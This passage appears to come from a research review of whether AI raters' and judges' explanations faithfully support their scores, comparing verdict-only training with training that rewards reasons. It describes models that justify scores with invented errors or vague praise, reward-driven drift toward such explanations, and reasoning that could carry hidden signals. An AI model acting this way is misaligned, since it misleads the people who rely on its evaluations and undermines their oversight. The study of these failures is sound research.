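The symbol ~ means that the model draws the score from a probability distribution. If the score depends on the list of errors, making the errors more severe should lower the score, and deleting errors should raise it.

In some edits, the experimenters changed the severity numbers by one or two points. In others, they had a language model rewrite the explanations to sound more or less serious. They also deleted errors, added invented ones, and added a "critical error" that covered the whole text at maximum severity, with a comment saying the error completely compromised the text's quality.

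The raters were Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. They rated news summaries from two datasets, QAGS and SummEval, and stories from a third, HANNA. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed, from the least to the most responsive of the three models.

| Edit to the list | Stories (HANNA) | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (QAGS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All severity numbers raised by 2 | 22–57 | 28–68 | 21–60 |
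| Numbers raised by 2 and wording made harsher | 26–75 | 61–79 | 36–59 |
| Numbers lowered by 2 and wording made milder | 65–93 | 55–86 | 43–56 |
| Critical error added | 19–44 | 50–71 | 24–51 |

After the experimenters added the critical error, 56 to 81 per cent of story scores stayed the same, depending on the model. Deleting errors also had a limited effect. Terentowicz and colleagues give detailed results for Nemotron's ratings of factual consistency on SummEval. When they deleted all but one error from lists of two, three or four, 32 to 37 per cent of the scores changed.

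These raters were general-purpose models given a prompt, and none had been trained on scores for the study. An explanation can therefore be loosely connected to its score even without score-only training.

### Why a score may stay the same

Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the explanations have limited faithfulness. But an unchanged score can have other causes, some of them reasonable.

A summary with two serious factual errors may still deserve its original low score after someone deletes one of them from the list, because the other may be enough to justify it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies a clear version of this problem in rule-based decisions. A family applies for public housing in the United States, but its assets are above the limit and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explains that the family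 was refused because of its assets, but if the family reduces them and applies again, it will be refused because it still owns the home. In 37 per cent of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a decision with several reasons, no change to the cited facts could reverse the decision.

When Nemotron rated stories, making the errors milder changed 93 per cent of scores, while making them more severe changed only 26 per cent, probably because many stories already had very low scores and a score can't fall below 1. That would also explain why the critical error had so little effect on the stories. It wouldn't explain why, in Nemotron's ratings of factual consistency on SummEval, over 90 per cent of the summaries with the highest score kept it when the experimenters made the errors more severe.

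The rater can still see the text when it gives the new score. If a summary is accurate and the edited list contains a comment that the summary is worthless, a good rater should arguably ignore the comment. The test therefore shows how much the list influences the score when the text is also available, and for many of these ratings the list has little influence. The influence of the text isn't necessarily a defect. Other influences are harder to defend, such as the misleading labels that *The Silent Judge* (2025) and Tapwal's *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) use to test judges. Some systems remove the uncertainty about whether the score depends on the list by computing the score directly from the listed errors.

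Chance could also explain some of the score changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and that even removing a comma may change a prediction. The main results from Terentowicz and colleagues don't include scores regenerated from unedited lists, so we can't tell how many changes would have happened without the edits. Oddly, when they lowered the severity of every error by one point, about 10 per cent of the summaries with the highest score got a lower one. Random variation could produce the same pattern, since the highest score can only go down.

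The size of the edit matters too. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate edits from 0 to 3. An edit of strength 0 is a paraphrase or an irrelevant change, while one of strength 3 clearly shifts support to a different answer. They then calculate a *flip rate* for each strength:

> FR(s) = edits of strength s that changed the answer ÷ all edits of strength s

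A model whose answers depend on its reasoning should have a high FR(3) and a low FR(0), so Le and colleagues use the difference between them as an overall measure. When they applied their scale to existing datasets of edited reasoning, more than half of the edits had a strength of 0 or 1. Earlier studies that expected these edits to change the answer may have underestimated how much the reasoning mattered. Raising one severity from 2 to 3 in a list of four errors could easily be a weak edit, although the critical-error edit can't be.

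Strong edits to the reasoning changed answers less often than strong edits to the question. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B changed its answer after 29 per cent of strong edits to its reasoning and 84 per cent of strong edits to the question. This resembles the raters' behaviour, since in both cases the model can still use the original input when someone alters its reasoning.

Edits made by someone else may also produce text that the model would never write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with *resampling*, in which the model writes many alternative continuations from a chosen point. We could have a rater explain and score the same essay a hundred times, then compare the scores that follow explanations mentioning a weak ending with the scores that follow the other explanations.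 This avoids unnatural text, but it needs many more runs, and it can't test a criticism that the rater makes every time, because there would be no explanations without it to compare.

When explanations are free-form, the test can instead make the connection look stronger than it is. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that write their reasoning before a verdict and concludes that the verdict only copies a decision already made in the prose. If an explanation ends with "so this deserves a 2", changing that sentence to "so this deserves a 1" will probably change the score, but that wouldn't show whether the reasons before it had any influence. An experimenter should remove the stated conclusion before editing the reasons.

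Many of these problems matter less in a before-and-after comparison than in a single measurement, because the trained rater and its starting model can both see the text and get the same types of edit. A drop in the flip rate for strong edits, with no similar drop for unedited lists, would be reasonable evidence that training had weakened the connection. The two models' original scores would need to have similar distributions, however, because a rater that gives more 1s after training has fewer scores that can fall.

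### The comparison with human tutors

*Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) examines how closely human graders' scores depend on the evidence they cite. It uses 400 marking records from 10 expert tutors, who graded 100 stories by secondary school students. Each record contains a tutor's marks on ten criteria, such as plot and description, along with written comments and passages the tutor highlighted as evidence for a criterion.

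The researchers calculate a "reconstructed" score from these parts, then remove parts to see how the score changes. Removing the entry for description lowered it by 34 per cent on average, and removing theme depth lowered it by 23 per cent. They report that removing highlighted passages had little effect, and suggest that tutors may use passages mainly to justify a grade they have already chosen.

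The formula can't support that conclusion. For each criterion, the reconstruction starts from this value:

> p = (1 ÷ number of passages) × sum over the passages of (marks for the criterion ÷ maximum marks)

The fraction in the sum is the same for every passage, because it depends only on the criterion. Suppose a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for description and highlights four passages. The formula then averages four values of 0.75. If we delete three of the passages, the average is still 0.75, whatever they contained and however much they influenced the tutor. If we delete the fourth as well, *p* becomes 0, because the researchers define it as 0 when there are no passages. So removing only some of the passages never has an effect, while removing all of them always does if the criterion has any marks and any weight. Both results follow from the formula, so they are not evidence about the tutors.

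The contrast between criteria has a similar weakness. The reconstructed score is a weighted sum over the criteria, so removing a criterion with a large weight and a high value of *p* lowers the score more. Talsania and colleagues measured which removals had the largest effects, put three high-impact criteria in one group and three low-impact criteria in another, and then tested whether removals from the first group had a larger effect. The average drops were about 25 per cent for the first group and under 1 per cent for the second, but a large difference was almost guaranteed because they had chosen the groups by the effect they were testing.

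The study also includes a regression that doesn't use the reconstruction, in which the number of passages highlighted for each criterion explained only 16 per cent of the variation in total scores. That's not surprising, since a tutor can highlight a passage because it is good or bad. One tutor, for example, highlighted four passages about characters and gave a third of the available marks.

Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the tutors' scores fixed and that their results don't identify what caused the grades. In a comparable human experiment, tutors would receive edited notes on an essay and mark it again. Without such an experiment, we don't know whether people would change their scores more often than Nemotron did after the deletions (32 to 37 per cent of the time).

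### How reliable is an automated auditor?

The audits of explanations and verdicts depend on a model's ability to detect incoherent reasoning. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested this ability on 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. They had a language model rewrite one step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the previous ones. Because they knew which step was wrong, they could check exactly the answers of the three judge models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

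When judges saw a solution up to and including the altered step and had to say whether that step followed, they caught the problem in 83 to 95 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, but it also objected to 30 per cent of the original, correct steps, compared with 10 to 11 per cent for the other two judges. When judges saw whole solutions, they reported an error in 88 to 94 per cent of the altered ones but identified the altered step in only 56 to 68 per cent. They also reported errors in 40 to 55 per cent of the solutions that had none.

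False alarms on this scale would make it hard to detect the effects of training. Suppose 5 per cent of a rater's explanations really are inconsistent with their scores before training and 10 per cent are afterwards. With o4-mini's rates for whole solutions (94 per cent detection and 40 per cent false alarms), the auditor would flag about 43 per cent of explanations before training and 46 per cent after.

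This example is probably too pessimistic for most audits of raters. The maths solutions had a median of 13 steps, while many explanations of scores are only a few sentences long, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Still, it shows why an audit should include both explanations that people have already judged sound and ones they have judged unsound. Researchers can use the auditor's results on these to estimate its error rates and correct for them.

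The judges were worse at noticing missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 per cent of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70 per cent deleted, the judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference scores averaged 2.2, but they came from GPT-4.1 rather than from people, and GPT-4.1 could see the full solution and the deleted steps. If auditors are similarly generous to explanations of scores, they will tend to miss vague ones, which can read smoothly while leaving out the reasons that would support the score.

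The result of an audit also depends on what the auditor is asked. When Arunkumar V asked language models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they approved nearly all the explanations, including those that would lead to another refusal if the person acted on them. A strong model did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. For vague explanations, asking "Which part of the answer lost the mark?" may work better than asking whether the explanation supports the score.

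### Consistent but fabricated

Even a perfect consistency audit can miss an invented error if the auditor sees only the explanation and the score, because it can't check the explanation against the text. The invented remark about wood making its own heat, for instance, would pass.

Jin and Chen's study suggests this can happen often. They collected 4,190 explanations in which a model had rejected a correct program. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an example that anyone could check. In another 14 per cent, it said the program broke a requirement that the task didn't contain, and in 13 per cent it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early. Most of the objections appear to describe defects that don't exist, though some may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous task.

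Most of GPT-4o's explanations for rejecting correct programs would have passed the audit. The study's error rates imply that GPT-4o wrongly rejected correct programs about 1,090 times under the two prompts that asked for explanations. Across all programs, correct and buggy, the auditor found only 63 of its explanations inconsistent with the verdict. That leaves about 1,000 explanations that supported the verdict but were wrong about the code.

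Editing the explanation wouldn't reveal that it is ungrounded either. If a rater lowers an essay's score because of an error it invented, deleting that error from the explanation raises the score again, so the explanation correctly passes the edit test for faithfulness.

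## Why a reward on the score alone leaves the explanation free to drift

A reward that depends only on the score still changes the explanation, because the rater writes both in one output and each update applies to all of it. The direction of the change depends on how often a given explanation leads to the right score.

### What the update reinforces

Write *x* for the input (the instructions and the text to rate), *r* for the explanation and *s* for the score. If the rater writes the explanation first, the probability of the whole output is a product:

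> π(r, s | x) = π(r | x) × π(s | x, r)

Here π(r | x) is the probability that the rater writes that explanation, and π(s | x, r) is the probability that it then gives that score. Suppose the reward is 1 when the score equals the human score *s\** and 0 otherwise. Let p(r) = π(s\* | x, r), the chance that explanation *r* leads to the right score. The average reward, summed over every explanation the rater could write, is

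> J = Σ π(r | x) × p(r)

Training moves the model's weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The product rule and the identity ∇π = π × ∇log π give

> ∇J = Σ π(r | x) × [ p(r) × ∇log π(r | x) + ∇p(r) ]

The ∇p(r) term changes how the rater gets from an explanation to a score. The ∇log π(r | x) term changes which explanations the rater writes, weighting each one by p(r). *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for models that reason before answering, where the reward for a piece of reasoning is in effect the probability that the correct answer follows it.

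The formula has no term for whether the explanation is true. Suppose a rater gives the spoon answer the correct 2 marks 90 per cent of the time, whether its explanation names the student's real misconception or falsely claims that the student wrote that wood makes its own heat. The formula gives both explanations the same weight.

Only differences in p(r) between explanations matter, because the probabilities of all explanations sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. If every explanation had the same p(r), the explanation term would average zero, but the explanations could still change. Each update uses a small random sample, so some wordings become more likely by chance. The same weights produce both explanations and scores, so an adjustment that improves the scores can also alter the explanations. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points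 out that two judges with the same chance of a correct verdict get the same reward, however different their explanations are.

### Eight judgments under GRPO

GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, compares each response's reward with those of its group by calculating an *advantage*:

> advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

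A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose a judge compares two answers eight times. Six judgments reach the right verdict, three with grounded explanations and three with vague ones such as "B is more detailed". The other two reach the wrong verdict. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.43 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the three grounded explanations and the three vague ones equally.

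If all eight judgments had been right, every advantage would have been zero. The judge would have learned nothing from the comparison, even if seven of the explanations were vague.

The standard form of GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually its own starting version. This slows drift but restrains good changes to the explanations as much as bad ones.

### The case for expecting better grounding

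The example didn't specify the explanations for the two wrong judgments. If both were vague, then all three grounded explanations led to the right verdict, but only three of the five vague ones did. The average advantage is +0.58 for grounded explanations and −0.35 for vague ones, so the update favours grounding even though no one checked the explanations.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about reasoning in general. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after incorrect reasoning, *c* the current share of correct reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the expected advantages are

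> correct reasoning: (1 − c) × (α − β) ÷ σ
>
> incorrect reasoning: −c × (α − β) ÷ σ

So if α is greater than β, training on answers alone makes correct reasoning more common. The same argument applies to raters if we replace "correct reasoning" with "grounded explanation". A judge that finds the bug in a program should pick the better program more often than one that doesn't look, and if so, score-only training should *improve* grounding.

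Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 32B on maths problems and had a smaller model check its reasoning. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, when the model was answering most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The theorem fails if α isn't greater than β, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If one wrong judgment in our example had a grounded explanation and the other a vague one, both kinds of explanation would average zero. If both had grounded explanations, the update would favour vague explanations. This could happen if the human labellers favour length over accuracy, or if careful explanations often end in a mistake. *FaithRL* (2026) describes how answer-only training reinforces lucky guesses and discourages sound reasoning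 that goes wrong at the last step.

### Why a choice between two answers gives weaker pressure

The gap between α and β depends partly on how easy it is to be right by chance. A judge that guesses at random is right half the time when choosing between two answers, but only about 9 per cent of the time when scoring from 0 to 10, if all scores are equally common.

Suppose half of a rater's explanations are grounded and lead to the right result 80 per cent of the time, while the other half do no better than chance. The formula above then gives a grounded explanation an expected advantage of 0.31 for the two-way choice and 0.71 for the eleven-level score. An exact score is harder to get right, so 80 per cent may be too generous for the longer scale. If grounded explanations lead to the right score only 50 per cent of the time, their advantage is 0.45, still higher than the 0.31 for the two-way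 choice.

If teachers give 60 per cent of essays the same grade, a rater that always gives that grade beats a coin toss, even on a scale with many levels. A reward based on distance from the human score, like the one Jin and colleagues use for essays, also gives partial credit to a rater that stays near the middle of the scale.

The pressure can be weak for another reason, which is that a score may depend on several pieces of evidence together. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, study models that select passages from a long document before answering a question. Under their assumptions, an answer-only reward never discourages selecting a passage the answer needs, but the encouragement has a ceiling:

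> 0 ≤ gradient ≤ q × (1 − q) × δ × P

Here *q* is the probability that the model selects the passage, δ is the most the passage can add to the expected reward, and P is the chance that the model has already selected whatever else makes the passage useful. Suppose a grade depends on four details that help only in combination, and the rater mentions each with probability 0.3. Then P, the chance that it has mentioned the other three, is 0.3³ = 0.027, and the ceiling is about 0.006δ, compared with 0.21δ for a detail that is useful alone. When Chen and colleagues trained models this way, the share of needed passages the models selected soon stopped rising. Their documents were 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long, so I expect the problem to be milder for a two-sentence science answer than for a long proof.

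### Idle text, surface cues or a private scratchpad

Both the theorem and the ceiling assume that what the rater writes or selects affects whether the rater is right. A rater can get good scores without grounded explanations in at least three ways, each of which leads to different predictions.

| Account | Replace the explanation with one that supports another score | Reword the explanation but keep its meaning | Expected failure |
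|---|---|---|---|
| Idle text: the model reads the score off the input | Score stays the same | Score stays the same | Either, depending on the model's earlier habits |
| Surface cues: the explanation names an easy cue and the score follows it | Score changes | Score stays the same | Vagueness |
| Private scratchpad: the wording carries information that readers can't see | Score may change | Score may change | Either, including fabrication |

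If the model has effectively settled on a score before it writes anything, p(r) is nearly the same for every explanation, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages fabricated references or vagueness. A limit on length would favour vagueness, since "B is better overall" is shorter than a list of errors. A model that tended to list specific errors before training might keep doing so, whether or not the errors are real.

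This idea has been studied as *post-hoc reasoning*, meaning reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion is already certain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it in a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks, cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. If so, explanations are most likely to have no effect on the score when a strong rater can recognise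 the right score without reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how answer-only training affects a model's reliance on its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 40 reasoning tasks and measured causal importance and sufficiency before and after. *Causal importance* is how much the probability of the model's answer shifts when its reasoning is cut short. *Sufficiency* is whether an outside model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning plus the question. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

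Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, as we would expect if the reasoning text did not contribute to the answer. The reasoning could also become vague as accuracy improved. On tasks such as transforming a matrix, it sometimes shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the instructions.

**Surface cues.** Here the explanation does affect the score, but it relies on easy-to-spot features such as length, formatting or tone. Wang and colleagues found that their judges gave fewer of the human raters' reasons after verdict-only training, and they favour this account. They argue that checking evidence takes more work and is only weakly related to a right-or-wrong reward, so the model drops it for easier cues that get nearly as much reward.

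One of their examples shows such a cue in a model they didn't train. A user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, and one response labelled its advertisements "Under 100 Characters". The explanation from OpenAI's o3-mini cited the label in that response's favor, while o3's explanation cited the other response's violation of the limit. Both models chose the right response and would have earned the same reward.

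The cue in this example is actually present in the text, as surface cues usually are. This account therefore predicts explanations that are true but uninformative about quality, rather than fabricated references. It also predicts that the rater will score answers wrongly when the cue doesn't match their quality, for instance when the longer answer is worse.

**A private scratchpad.** The explanation might help the model reach the right score in a way that no reader could follow. A phrase could come to mean "give this a 2", regardless of what it says about the student. A false claim that reliably led to the right score would have a high p(r), so training would reinforce it. Of the three accounts, this one most clearly explains how training could reward fabrication. In Yu and colleagues' terms, such text would have high causal importance and low sufficiency.

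Lanham and colleagues found little sign of this in their model. Replacing its reasoning with strings of dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, so the reasoning didn't help merely by giving the model more time to compute. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the exact wording wasn't carrying hidden information either. But these results are for one model from 2023, and long training on scores could have a different effect.

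More than one account can also apply at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that their judges often pick the winner first and then write praise for it. Such praise is closer to idle text than to reasoning from surface cues.

### Agreement between reasoning and answer during training

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning supported its answer during GRPO training that rewarded only the answer. At several points in training, they took 16 responses to each of eight problems and used OpenAI's o3 to label the reasoning as aligned with the answer, partially aligned or misaligned. The paper calls this faithfulness, but it is closer to rationale-score consistency, since o3 was given only the text. On a small set of outputs from one Qwen model, o3's labels agreed fairly well with those of two other models (Cohen's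 kappas of 0.75 and 0.65).

The results differed by model and subject. After training on only eight maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B gave aligned reasoning with its correct answers much less often than two smaller Qwen models did. Llama came within 1 per cent of its highest training reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for the maths-specialised Qwen model. By that point, Llama had improved by only 10.8 percentage points on a separate maths test, compared with Qwen's 29.7. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised answers. In Wen and colleagues' terms, memorisation pushes β towards 1, because the answer is right whatever the reasoning says, so the reward no longer favours good reasoning. On science questions, alignment was high for all the models.

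Llama's reasoning supported its answers more often when the researchers had first fine-tuned it on worked reasoning rather than on final solutions to the same problems.

These tasks were maths, science and graph puzzles rather than rating, and a reader can often see when the reasoning doesn't produce the answer. A grade is easier to support, because a little general praise and a little general criticism will fit a 2 out of 3. A rater's explanations could therefore become much vaguer and still fit the scores almost as well.

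Answer-only training doesn't always weaken the link between a model's explanation and its answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that it often made the reasoning of models that handle images and text less faithful. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to act and when to abstain, an accuracy-only reward left faithfulness about the same as in the starting model. Three training runs with that reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so a decline in a single trained rater may be due to chance variation between runs.

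## Judges trained to pick the better of two answers

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University trained one copy of a judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, and compared both with the original judge. Few studies include both a measurement before training and a second trained copy, so this is the most direct test so far of whether score-only training erodes explanations.

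### Counting the human reasons a judge also gives

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their preferences. The comments are loose prose, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split them into *atomic* points, each making a single claim. They told it to keep specific faults, merge duplicates, and drop neutral or vague remarks. The test set has 1,000 pairs of answers from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, with three to seven points per pair (4.4 on average). The researchers read 93 of the lists of points and found them true to the original comments.

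In the test, the judge lists five reasons before giving its verdict. A second model, the matcher, compares the reasons with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. A full match must include the same key conditions and evidence. A reason gets 0 if it contradicts the human point or is too general to locate the problem.

Each reason can count towards only one human point, because otherwise a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" could match several. Let *s(i, j)* be the score for matching human point *i* with the judge's reason *j*. A program finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, divides that total by the number of human points, and averages the result over all comparisons:

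> S = highest possible sum of s(i, j) over one-to-one pairings
>
> human-reason recall = average of (S ÷ number of human points)

In the advertisement example, which had a limit of 100, the annotators' comments yielded four reasons. One answer left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while the other left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 gave three of these reasons, for a recall of 0.75, and o3-mini gave none.

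Across 19 models, the best recall was about 0.4. It's hard to say how bad that is without knowing how often two annotators give the same reasons. The choice of matcher made little difference to the models' average scores, since those from Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983).

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model has different goals from its developers but behaves as they want during training so that they won't change it. This study doesn't test for hidden goals. Under its definition, a judge that picks the right answer because of the answer's formatting is deceptively aligned, even if the judge isn't deceptive.

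### Recall before and after training

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on HelpSteer3 with GRPO. They also tested recall on 207 creative-writing comparisons with a different group of annotators.

| Judge | Recall on HelpSteer3 | Recall on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

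Verdict-only training lowered recall by 16 per cent on HelpSteer3 and by 30 per cent on creative writing. The two trained copies became about equally accurate in their verdicts, so someone who monitored only accuracy during training would have seen no difference between them.

Training on reasons rewarded the judge for giving the annotators' reasons on HelpSteer3, so its higher recall on other HelpSteer3 examples is unsurprising. The researchers used a different matcher for the test, which makes it less likely that the judge had merely learned what one matcher accepts. On creative writing, recall rose by only 0.014, which could easily be noise with 207 comparisons. More clearly, training on reasons avoided the loss there that came with verdict-only training.

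### From located faults to general praise

Wang and colleagues also sorted the judges' reasons into three groups. *Evidence-grounded* reasons cite something specific, such as where an error occurs. *Criterion-grounded* reasons sound professional but don't locate the problem, as in "the code has a logical error". The rest are generic or about style, such as "Response B is more detailed".

Before training, 93.6 per cent of the reasons were evidence-grounded. After verdict-only training, 45.4 per cent were evidence-grounded, 32.7 per cent were criterion-grounded, and 21.8 per cent were generic or about style. With the explanation reward, the evidence-grounded share rose to 98.7 per cent.

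DeepSeek-R1 then checked each reason for seven flaws, including a focus on style alone, claims that nobody could verify from the answers, and contradictions with the judge's other reasons. One-sided praise, which praises one answer without comparing it with the other, increased most after verdict-only training, from 17.76 per cent of reasons to 61.97 per cent. With the explanation reward, it made up 0.05 per cent.

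The shift from criticism to praise may account for part of the drop in recall. GPT-5 kept only faults in the human lists, so a judge that makes this shift will usually lose recall, even if its praise is specific and true. The share of evidence-grounded reasons doesn't have this problem, because praise can also cite evidence ("B tests its function on an empty list"). I therefore take the halving of that share as stronger evidence of vagueness than the fall in recall.

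The two measures also fell by different amounts. If both describe the same lists of five reasons, the judge's evidence-grounded reasons fell from about 4.7 to 2.3 per comparison, while the human points it matched fell only from about 1.1 to 0.9. Most of the specific reasons that disappeared were therefore ones the annotators hadn't given. Some may have been real faults that the annotators overlooked, and others trivial or false. If many were false, losing them was partly an improvement.

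### Multiplying the two rewards

For the copy trained on reasons, Wang and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

> reward = verdict reward × explanation reward

The verdict reward is the usual 1 or 0. The explanation reward is *average precision*, a measure borrowed from research on search engines:

> average precision = Σ (P@k × I(k)) ÷ number of human points

Here I(k) is 1 if the judge's *k*-th reason matches a human point and 0 if not, and P@k is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the annotators made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. P@1 is 1 and P@3 is 2/3, so average precision is (1 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If the judge moves the second matching reason from third to second, average precision rises to 0.50. The reward therefore favours listing matching reasons first.

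In the earlier example of eight judgments (three right and grounded, three right but vague, two wrong), suppose the grounded explanations have an average precision of 0.6 and the vague ones 0.1. The rewards are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The advantages are about +1.28 for each grounded judgment, −0.61 for each vague one and −0.99 for each wrong one. With the verdict reward alone, the grounded and vague judgments each got +0.58. Training now makes the vague judgments less likely, even though their verdicts were right.

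The product also helps when every verdict is correct. If eight judgments all reach the correct verdict, but one is grounded and seven are vague, a verdict-only reward gives all eight an advantage of zero. The product gives the grounded one +2.65 and each vague one −0.38.

Wang and colleagues tried rewarding only the explanation, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. This is the reverse of score-only training: the reward had no term for the verdict, so training didn't constrain it. Summing the explanation and verdict rewards didn't solve the problem either. The verdict was inconsistent with the explanation in 16.5 per cent of cases with the sum, compared with 0.9 per cent when the two rewards were multiplied. Unlike the sum, the product rewards good reasons only when the verdict is right.

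A drawback of the product is that a right verdict earns nothing if none of its reasons match the annotators', even if the judge found a real fault that they missed. This could have made the judge learn verdicts more slowly, but there was no sign of that in training.

### More accurate verdicts

The explanation reward also improved accuracy on two benchmarks that the researchers hadn't trained on. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle differences without being misled by style, and JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

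| Judge | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, verdicts and reasons | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

These gains are some evidence that a judge's explanations affect its verdicts. If the judge based its verdict on the two answers alone, there would be no obvious reason why training it to write better explanations should make its verdicts more accurate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same weights produce the explanation and the verdict, so learning to write about faults could also make a model better at recognising them before it writes anything.

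Wang and colleagues then used the judges to train chatbots. The chatbot trained with the explanation-rewarded judge scored 69.1 per cent on creative writing, compared with 62.0 per cent for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On a set of hard prompts the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 per cent, but their margins of error overlap.

### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ran a similar comparison and found clear erosion in one of two judges. They measured *spurious correctness*, the share of right verdicts that come with an unsound explanation:

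> spurious correctness = right verdicts with a rejected explanation ÷ all right verdicts

In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better answer comforts them. A judge picks that answer because it uses a bulleted list. The verdict is right and the answer does contain a list, but the list isn't what makes it better.

Gemini 3 Pro judges whether each explanation is sound by comparing it with a reference explanation and checking whether it identifies the decisive difference between the answers. Gemini also wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it combined the annotators' comments. For two other test sets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it was given only which answer was supposed to be better and had to infer the reason.

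Lai and colleagues trained one version of each judge on verdicts alone. Another version got a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and a checking model accepted the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The table shows spurious correctness as a percentage.

| Judge and test set | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
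| Qwen3-8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

Verdict-only training raised spurious correctness by 7 to 9 percentage points in the larger judge but hardly changed it in the smaller one.

Spurious correctness can rise without any explanation getting worse, because training changes which verdicts are right and the newly right ones may come with poor explanations. We can check for this with the share of *all* comparisons that have both a right verdict and an accepted explanation. For the larger judge on HelpSteer3, that share fell from 44.5 to 40.1 per cent, so its explanations did get worse. For the smaller judge on RewardBench 2, verdict-only training raised the share from 62.4 to 66.1 per cent, even though spurious correctness also rose slightly.

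It isn't clear why the two judges differ. The smaller one's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent while the larger one's barely changed, so perhaps learning to find real faults offset the drift. But the smaller judge's explanations didn't deteriorate on HelpSteer3 either, where its accuracy stayed at 72.9 per cent. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was apparently only one training run per judge and reward.

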